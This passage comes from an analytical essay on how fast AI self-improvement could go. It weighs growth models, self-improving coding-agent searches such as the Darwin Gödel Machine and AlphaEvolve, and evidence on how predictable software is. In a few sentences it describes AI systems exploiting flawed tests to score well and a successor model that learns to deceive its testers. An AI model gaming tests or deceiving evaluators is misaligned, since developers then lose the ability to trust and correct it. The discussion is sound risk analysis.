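They reached 1.2 by adjusting Epoch's measured figure of 1.4. They doubled it because better training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. They then cut it to 3 because experiments would get no extra computation, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger machines to invent new methods for, and to 1.2 because returns should get worse over time. Some of these adjustments are based on data, but others are educated guesses.

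Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while. This estimate follows almost entirely from the range, because they spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58 percent of it above 1. They also estimate about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years of progress would.

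Most of the speed in the central case comes from the initial jump. At the central values, the pace of progress would double only after software had doubled 20 times, and it would take even more doublings if returns worsened, as they do in the simulation. The eightfold jump is a cautious choice within a range of 2 to 32, based partly on a survey of five researchers. Their estimates of how much AI progress as a whole would speed up ranged from 2 to 20 times. The guess with the least support is how much room for improvement software has left. Davidson and Houlden put this at 6 to 16 factors of ten, partly by guessing how far someone could improve on the way human brains learn. They suggest 3 to 30 times for fundamental improvements to it, but give no strong reason why the figure could not be 300.

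*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that AI already does everything and models research in which some tasks always remain for people. Software has to improve so that AI does more work per unit of computation on the tasks it can already do and also takes over a growing share of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow progress, and if only the share grows, the developer has to spread the same computing power over more work.

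Tadepalli calculates the returns for efficiency from growth in the efficiency of AI software, about 2.5-fold a year, and in research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. This gives returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, but the 2.5 figure combines four estimates that run from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. To estimate the returns for the share of tasks that AI can automate, he uses METR's data on the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks have a similar distribution of lengths to the ones METR tested, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. The resulting returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

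Both returns came out above 1 in 49 percent of his 200,000 simulated cases. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. He calls them weak and "somewhat cobbled together", and he leaves out the computation that experiments need. The exercise is most useful for showing where better data would help. Knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

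The forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of fast takeoff, depends much more on judgement. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that AI matches the best human coders in March 2027, while working faster and in many copies. They then guess how long people would need to reach each later milestone with no AI help and no extra computing power for training, and how much AI would speed up the work.

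| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coders | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), or none at all with 15 percent probability |
| AI matches the best AI researchers | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| AI is vastly better than any AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| AI is vastly better than people at every mental task | 2,000 | |

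At a speed-up of 25, for example, 19 years of human work would take about nine months, and less as the speed-up rises during that time. The median time from the first milestone to the last is about a year, but the 80 percent interval for the date of the last milestone runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and pointed readers to a newer model.

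Equations and thousands of simulations make such forecasts look better supported than they are. A simulation's results are only as reliable as its inputs, and a reader who remembers only "60 percent" or "one year" will miss how much of the forecast depends on guesses. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Writing the guesses down is still useful, since anyone can change one and see how the results change. The results support only the modest conclusion that the historical record is compatible with both acceleration and slowdown.

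### Where foresight enters

None of these models has a term for how well the developer understands its systems. Efficiency can grow in the equations even if nobody knows why a change worked, what else it did or what the next AI system will be able to do. Poor foresight could therefore slow the modeled growth only by changing one of the numbers in the equations.

Foresight would most directly change $\delta$, the productivity of research, because experiments use computation and many of them fail. Forethought lists ways plentiful AI labour could get more out of each experiment. AI could catch bugs before an experiment starts, try the most promising ideas first, stop a run when the answer is clear, and predict the results of large experiments from small ones. These are all forms of foresight, and they matter most when computing power is fixed.

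Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them and interpret the results. They guess that an AI that also chose and interpreted experiments as well as the best researchers would make research 25 times faster, which implies that good judgement about experiments speeds up research by about a further factor of five.

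However, an AI could supply this judgement instead of the people in charge. It might become very good at predicting which changes will raise a test score, while the company knows less and less about how its AI systems work or what they would do outside the tests. Self-improvement would then speed up as the developer's foresight declined. So the growth models depend on some foresight about research, but not on the kind that would make the process safe.

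The third assumption is about the time people spend on checking. Forethought's forecast explicitly assumes no pauses to help people understand developments, make sure the AI is safe or assess legal risks. Its estimate of how much progress would fit into a year is therefore for a developer that has decided not to pause for these checks.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes checking in the equations. He borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, the reproduction number, which is how many new cases each case causes. For AI research he defines it as

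$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if the whole gain reached the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The fraction $\chi$ is the part of the possible gain that survives testing, human review and integration into that system. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements later, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. In a hypothetical case where $a/\sigma$ is 1.5, a developer that turns 80 percent of the possible gains into working improvements has $\mathcal{R} = 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, while one that turns 50 percent has $\mathcal{R} = 0.75$.

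The length of the development cycle also limits growth, because an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}$ per cycle, however fast the research goes. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.2$ and a six-month cycle, the gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.44 a year. Adding two months of testing to each cycle would lower that limit to about 1.31. Longer testing therefore slows the loop without necessarily stopping it. Burtsev chose his own values to illustrate different cases, and says that the key quantities have no direct empirical estimates yet.

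Burtsev's model gives the strongest support to the first objection, that weak foresight will make self-improvement slow. A developer that can't tell good changes from bad ones will waste experiments and build on faults, which could lower $\chi$ enough to end the acceleration. But Burtsev measures capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks, so a successor that completes them at lower cost counts as an improvement even if it has also learned to deceive its testers. Unlike faults that make a model worse at research, dangerous behaviour doesn't slow self-improvement unless someone notices it and decides to stop.

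### Thorstad's and Lambert's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are far too strong. He criticizes a demanding version of the hypothesis, in which machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical constraints limit growth, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

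His evidence that ideas get harder to find includes data on drugs and computer chips. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

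But the growth models already include this effect as $\beta$. What matters is its size, and the chip example supports the case for rapid growth. If research productivity fell eighteenfold while chips kept doubling every two years, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Chips doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of output, far above the one that a self-sustaining loop needs. The comparison is too favorable to AI, because chip-makers also bought ever more expensive factories, but it shows that returns can be high enough for explosive growth even when research productivity falls steeply.

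Thorstad has a stronger case against arguments from a single point on the curve. The philosopher David Chalmers had compared what Alan Turing could design with what an average person could, to defend the idea that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing can't show that returns stay high through many rounds. Ord's mathematics supports him, because whether growth explodes depends on the whole curve, and no measurement over a limited stretch can show whether it will. Every estimate of returns cited above has the same problem, and returns below 1 today would not rule out an explosion later.

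Like Felten, Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. His examples include weather prediction and protein folding as well as chess. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might therefore bring a much smaller gain in what AI can do. Forethought compares a thousandfold increase in effective compute (training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) with about three years of recent progress, such as the step from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. That step was large, but it is hard to say how large the equivalent would be for systems that start at the level of top researchers. Thorstad's doubts apply much more strongly to growth that continues through many orders of magnitude than to a year or two of very fast progress, which the table of doublings shows could happen even while growth was slowing.

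Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, responds to AI 2027 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He argues that speed-ups as large as the forecast's would require research to consist mainly of writing code and using computers efficiently. In his experience, researchers also look through the data, build intuitions and sometimes risk a large training run on a hunch. AI systems are good at rapid trial and error on narrow signals such as the loss or a test score. He thinks this improves a model a little but does not produce the kind of idea that led someone to try training GPT-3.

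A reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely replied under the essay that the forecast allows for much of this. It assumes only a fivefold speed-up from AI coders, and larger ones only from AI that also matches the best people at the messy parts of research. The disagreement is then about how many years it will take to get from a superb AI coder to a superb AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of four years is a guess, and Lambert's experience is a reason to make it longer.

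Lambert also expected that companies would not give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and that AI would progress a great deal without obviously accelerating. The second expectation looks wrong at Anthropic, where METR found much faster progress in 2026. His view of judgement looks more accurate, since people at the leading companies still decide most of what to pursue and which results to believe.

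One of Lambert's own examples doesn't fit his argument well. While developing a model called Tülu 3, his team added a small set of artificial training examples meant to teach it to follow instructions, and found that it also got better at mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find and says that steadily optimising a score can't produce this kind of result. But the team didn't have to foresee or understand the effect to benefit from it. If many improvements are like this, a developer's progress depends less on its insight than on how many changes it can try and how reliably it can recognise the ones that worked.

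## Improving a system by trial and test, without understanding it

A program that rewrites itself must decide which changes to keep. It can work out in advance that a change will help, which takes a great deal of foresight, or it can make the change and measure the result. Researchers have proposed both kinds of design under confusingly similar names, but the practical systems all use the second method.

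### Proof before every change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has a proof that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and a utility function, which puts a number on how well things are going by its builder's standards. Schmidhuber's retrospective *2006* (2007) adds to the axioms whatever the builder knows about the environment. A proof searcher then works through possible proofs until it finds a program $p$ for which it can show that

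$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } p \text{ now}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is the expected utility. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A machine that switches has therefore proved that waiting isn't worth it, and can't get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

Nobody can meet these conditions for a modern AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool may help the agent in one setup but confuse it in another, and a proof would have to settle this beforehand. Even a valid proof depends on its premises, so if the builder left something important out of $U$, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite was best.

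Trial and test predates the Gödel machine. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that made up rules of thumb, tried them out and kept the useful ones, including rules for making up rules. With Lenat removing its bad ideas, it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981. But as Yudkowsky pointed out in his debate with Hanson, its improvements led to too few further improvements, and its progress stalled.

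### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a benchmark. It modifies coding agents, each made up of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. It changes only the code. In the main experiment, the model was always Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the first agent could do little more than run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check whether a fix works.

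A cycle goes like this:

1. **Choose a parent.** An archive holds every working agent so far. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to
$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$
where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is how many working children it has. An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solved half the tasks and about 0.05 if it solved a fifth. After four children, the stronger agent's weight falls to 0.1.
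2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer.
3. **Make the change.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. **Score the child.** It attempts ten tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40 percent of these and ranks in the top two, it attempts another 140.
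5. **Keep or discard it.** A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

One of these requests concerned the file editor. The child gained a command that replaces one exact piece of text and makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than once. Many later improvements built on this child, though nobody had to predict that they would.

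About half of all children could no longer edit code. This resembles the brittleness Lanier described, but here the failures cost only money, because the parent was still in the archive. The best agent's line of descent twice included a child that scored below its parent.

### What eighty cycles achieved

After 80 cycles, which took two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, up from 20.0 percent. This roughly matched the best open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, which skilled engineers had designed by hand around the same model and which solved 51.0 percent of the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the search on both SWE-bench and 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

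| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any search | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full search | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

As the last row shows, the search achieved almost nothing without the archive, because one bad change held back everything after it. A developer that can't predict which changes will turn out badly can still make progress if it keeps the old versions and can go back to them.

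The Polyglot scores also show how a search can overstate improvement. The best agent it found solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 percent of the whole benchmark, while the original agent solved about 14 percent of both. Chance probably explains part of the difference. If an agent solves 30 percent of such tasks on average, its score on a random 50 has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/50}$, or 6.5 percentage points. A search that keeps the highest of many scores will favour agents that were lucky or happened to suit those tasks.

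Longer tests would reduce the problem, but testing is already expensive. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing the 40 or so working child agents must have taken well over half of the $22,000.

### Searches with cheaper tests

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop to improve programs for other purposes. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system gives Gemini models some earlier programs with their scores, and the models propose edits. It then runs each new version and stores it with its score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that a few thousand proposals are enough, whereas an earlier system with weaker models needed millions.

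AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity on average. A third result fed back into AI development by speeding up a piece of code used to train Gemini. The new code ran 23 percent faster than the version experts had tuned, took days instead of months to develop, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. At 1 percent per round, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say each round of feedback takes months. They give no figure for the cost, but Gibney (2025), in *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, reported that the system used too much computing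 power for DeepMind to offer it freely.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. VentureBeat describes how an agent reads the code that trains a small language model, edits it, trains for about five minutes and checks the loss on text kept out of training. The agent keeps the edit if the loss falls and undoes the edit otherwise. One night's 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day run, according to Fortune (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. Together, those 20 changes made a larger model train 11 percent faster.

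The larger model had to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that the agent's changes cut the time this took from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Willison (2026) quotes a note by Karpathy that gives the time in late January as 3.04 hours, so earlier changes had saved far more, though over several weeks.

Karpathy's agent needed about 35 attempts to find each useful change, and it found one about every two and a half hours. A person with the same success rate who made one attempt a day would need over a month to find each one.

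METR counts results like these as anecdotes and sees more value in public contests, where agents try to beat a record that people have built up over time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes a two-week attempt in which agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to reduce the number of training steps a small model needs to reach a set loss. The agents could change the training method and its settings but not the model's design. In about 10,000 runs, they lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 percent. The runs used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $42,000 at three dollars an hour, the rate Karpathy's January figures imply for slightly older chips.

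### Why the gains level off

A search that always starts from the same program soon gains less from each extra attempt. If the results vary like random draws from a bell curve, each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the last: on average, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

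Searches can delay this by building on earlier successes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve do. AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues made it restart from the original program every time. But the limit remains if the model proposing the changes stays the same. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) find in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, especially when the model has to judge its own work. Prime Intellect's 2 percent looks like slow progress too, although people had presumably already found the easier improvements, and the agents were still setting records in every session.

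A better model can raise the best score an agent reaches. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 percent in the original agent. The changes to the agent had clearly helped more than one model. The changes in the best Polyglot agent carried over less well, since the two Claude models the team tried in it each gained little more than one percentage point.

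The obvious next step is to let the search retrain the model itself, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work because of the expense. Each test would then take far longer. If each of Karpathy's 700 trials had taken three months, running them one after another would have taken 175 years. Developers can run the trials on small models instead, as he did, but then they have to predict which results will carry over to large ones. His results carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, which is still tiny by commercial standards.

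The tasks are also narrow. A computer can check a multiplication method or measure a program's speed without human judgement, and search has gone furthest where checking is that reliable. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. Sunehag (2026) mentions this proof in *From Grind to Grasp*, which distinguishes "grind", success through a great deal of work, from "grasp", the ability to succeed with little. A company that wants to improve a model's research judgement has no comparably reliable way to test it.

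### A better product or a better improver

These improvements form a runaway loop only if the improved system is also better at making improvements. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes, and warn that better agents are not necessarily better improvers. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster training code is a better product, but it helps the improver only indirectly, by making the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train.

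The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further, because each new agent can change its successors. Changing an agent is a coding task, so a coding benchmark is a reasonable measure of that skill. The experiments offer some evidence that the skill improved. When the original agent made all the changes, 32.5 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 percent in the full search, where new agents also made changes. The full search also reached a final score 11 percentage points higher, although it cost more than twice as much.

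But applying changes is only part of an improver's job. A fixed model proposed the changes, a fixed benchmark evaluated them and a fixed formula selected the parents. Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in Hyperagents, even the procedure for making changes can be edited.

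Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if each successor makes a comparable further improvement with less work, and this continues from one successor to the next. A growing AI share of the work is not enough. A direct experiment would be to give the first and last agents the same unimproved program and the same budget, then compare how much each improved it. Zhang and colleagues did not run this experiment. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

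Sunehag points out that progress could still speed up without such a system if the total amount of work grows quickly enough. A company with rapidly growing computing power could therefore speed up its progress for a while even if its improver never gets better.

### Control depends on the test

These searches weaken the argument that self-improvement must be slow because nobody can foresee the effects of a change. When a test is quick and accurate, a developer can try hundreds of changes and keep the few that work without knowing why they work. But the search still depends on some foresight. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of attempts rather than millions because its models make educated guesses, and people need some foresight to write the test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering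 which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions.

Google didn't rely on scores alone either. Its new scheduling rule only ranks machines that other software has already judged able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine that can't run it. In the Gemini code, AlphaEvolve could change how a calculation was split up but not the calculation itself, and engineers tested the result on inputs that the search had not used. The scheduling rule is also short enough to understand. If a job would use a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processing power and $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

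$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

A job that would use half the processing power and half the memory scores −3. One that would use half the processing power but a tenth of the memory scores −5.8, because it would leave memory that other jobs might be unable to use. Google preferred this rule to one from reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it. So a search without understanding can produce something that people understand afterwards, but a new set of model weights is much harder to understand.

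The search can worsen anything the test doesn't measure. Such systems have also exploited flawed tests, scoring well without doing what their developers wanted. More searching makes this more likely. Suppose one proposed change in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the test and gets a winning score. A search with 700 attempts has about a 7 percent chance of finding at least one such change, and one with 10,000 attempts has about a 63 percent chance. A test that was good enough for Karpathy's two-day run may therefore be too weak for a company running millions of experiments.

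The company's hardest problem is that the properties it most needs to test take the longest to appear. It can find out in five minutes of training whether a change lowers the loss, but it can't find out that quickly whether the resulting model will behave well months later, when the model has the company's passwords and is training its own successor.

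## How predictable ordinary software is

Sceptics who argue from programming experience often have in mind projects that finished late and far over budget. Those overruns measure how well people predict the time and money their own work will take. Predicting where a finished program will fail and predicting how a failure will spread through connected systems are separate problems, and a company can be good at one of the three and poor at the others.

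### Cost and schedule

On average, software projects take about 30 percent more work than their planners estimate, and the estimates have hardly improved since the 1980s, according to a research review, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014). An earlier paper, *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen), compared ten surveys and concluded that 60 to 80 percent of projects went over budget or schedule, with an average overrun of 30 to 40 percent. None of the surveys used a random sample.

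A minority of projects do far worse than these averages. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 projects, mostly at American public agencies, and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent. But one project in six went over budget by an average of 200 percent. Those projects add about 33 percentage points to the overall average ($200/6$), so the rest must have come in about 8 percent under budget on average.

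Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected a larger sample of 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, with cost data for 4,677. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate. In the worst case, a small customisation job with a budget of $1,500 ended up costing $425,000. Above twice the estimate, the overruns fit a power law, a curve that falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. If $X$ is the final cost divided by the estimate, the fitted curve gives

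$$P(X > x \mid X > 2) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}$$

Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 41 percent cost more than four times the estimate and 5 percent cost more than twenty times. The true overruns may be worse, because only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that extreme overruns happen when trouble in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, in which a randomly chosen component ran over budget and passed the overrun on to everything connected to it. The simulated costs also fit a power law, but only above about 29 times the estimate, whereas real costs fit one from twice the estimate. The simulation shows that chain reactions could cause extreme overruns, but it is weak evidence that they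 usually do.

People still cite a more alarming figure from 1994, when the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported an average cost overrun of 189 percent among projects that had run into problems. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, could not establish whether this meant 189 percent more than the estimate or 189 percent of it, which would be an overrun of 89 percent. Standish had asked executives to share "failure stories", and it refused to explain its methods, saying that would be like giving away its business. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and found that the results did not reflect what had happened in those projects.

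Some of the usual overrun comes from competitive bidding and has little to do with software. Jørgensen found that underestimates are most common where firms compete on price, since a low estimate is more likely to win the contract. In-house projects show no such tendency. But estimators everywhere are overconfident, and the ranges they expect to contain the actual figure 90 percent of the time are too narrow.

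This record is weak evidence against a fast takeoff. A takeoff expected to last 12 months would last about 16 if it overran like an average software project. If it took three times as long as expected, it would last three years, which many people would still call fast. Research is harder to schedule than a payroll system, so a sensible allowance would be larger, and the long tail of overruns is a good reason to distrust a narrow range of dates. But these figures measure delay and expense, and they don't show that software eventually stops improving.

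### Defects and change

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as a slow computer or an awkward programming language, and better tools can remove them. The essential difficulty is working out exactly what a program must do and how its many parts should fit together. Removing all the accidental work would make programmers ten times more productive only if it took up at least nine-tenths of their time, and Brooks doubted that it did. He assumed that people would do the essential work, so his limit might not apply to an AI that can also work out what to build.

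Meir Lehman, who studied how OS/360 grew, proposed a series of laws of software evolution from 1974 onwards. According to two of them, a program in real-world use becomes less and less satisfactory unless it keeps changing, and it grows more complex as it changes unless someone works to prevent this. Lehman exempted programs that a specification defines completely, such as one that calculates square roots. An air-traffic system never has a final specification, partly because controllers change how they work once they start using the system. Its developers therefore can't foresee every change it will need.

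Lehman expected a program's growth to slow as it became more complex. But Godfrey and Tu found in *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000) that the core of Linux was growing at an increasing rate. More than half of its code was drivers for particular devices, which programmers can usually add without understanding much of the rest. A system can therefore grow quickly even if nobody understands all of it, provided its parts are separate enough.

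Programmers can also be wrong about what causes faults in their own code. *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) reports a survey of Microsoft developers that received 564 replies. The developers based their opinions mainly on personal experience and ranked research papers near the bottom of their influences. Developers of a web service with 85 million lines of code tended to think that teams spread over several locations write code with as few faults as teams in one place, while developers of an operating system with 150 million lines tended to disagree.

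Devanbu and colleagues then checked the repair history of at least 400,000 files in each project, allowing for each file's size, how often it had changed, how many people had worked on it and how much of the work one person had done. Location made almost no difference in either project. Only the web-service developers had been right about their own project, although both groups had plenty of experience working across locations.

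That study covered only one belief on two projects, so it doesn't show that programmers' intuitions are generally bad. In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2021), Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues tested five old beliefs on exercises by 1,356 developers and found clear support for only one, that attention to quality makes programmers more productive. More experienced developers were neither faster nor less prone to errors. But each exercise typically took an afternoon, and sceptical veterans base their views on much larger systems. Both studies are a reason to ask for data before accepting that long experience of software makes someone a good judge of takeoff speed.

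### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. About 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike (2024) explained the cause in *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*:

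1. In February, the company had introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code that supplied values for those fields supplied only 20.
2. In the tests and the early releases, the last field always held a wildcard, which accepts anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value.
3. A new rule on 19 July had a specific condition in that field. Falcon looked for a 21st value and read past the end of the list in memory.
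4. The program that checked new files before release had missed the problem, because it also assumed that there would be 21 values.
5. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where an error like this crashes the whole computer. It also loads early, so many computers crashed again whenever they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed before they could download the correction. People had to start those computers in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took about ten days to get nearly all of them running again.

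The mismatch had been there for months and similar files had worked, so nobody could have foreseen the failure from the record before 19 July. CrowdStrike let its customers delay new versions of Falcon itself, but it sent data files like this one to all of them at once. It has since begun releasing these files in stages.

### Proofs and staged releases

Some software is far more predictable. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code match a mathematical specification, with a computer checking every step. The proof rules out whole classes of faults, including reads past the end of a list like the one that crashed Falcon. Testing had found 16 faults in the code, and work on the proof found another 144.

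The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse, while the design and code took about two. One change to less than 5 percent of the code took another person-year to verify. AI systems that write proofs should greatly reduce this work, but someone still has to write the right specification. The 2009 proof also assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler translated the C code correctly.

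Most companies use a cheaper method called staged release. They give a new version to a small share of users first, watch for trouble and go back to the old version if they find any. Suppose a fault crashes one computer in 1,000. A company that tries the new version on 3,000 computers has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash ($1 - 0.999^{3000}$), even if nobody knew what might go wrong. A staged release would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's fault within minutes.

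### Two large rewrites in 2026

Programmers generally advise against rewriting a large program in another language. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how these projects tend to overrun. A team expects to need nine months, but the work can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version, and the team then has to add them to the new one.

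Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, thought a small team would need a year to rewrite it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it to Rust in 11 days by supervising agents that ran mostly on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the rewrite as a success. But there is outside evidence that the new version works. On 19 July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Anthropic's coding agent and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

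*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub also rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent, in more than 800,000 lines of Rust over about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Both projects started from working software, so people had already done much of what Brooks called the essential work. The rewrites are better evidence that AI can speed up translation than that it can speed up design. They still count heavily against Lanier's view that brittleness keeps old code in place, because replacing old code now costs so much less.

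Software can now change quickly without anyone reading all of it. At one line a second, reading a program the size of the old Bun would take about 149 hours, or more than 13 hours a day for 11 days. According to Willison, Sumner's methods included trial runs and adversarial review, a deliberate search for faults.

### When AI developers can test and repair

Software has grown quickly even though programmers predict its behavior poorly, because they can try a change, see what happens, and repair or undo it. AI developers can do the same when a new model crashes or scores worse on a benchmark.

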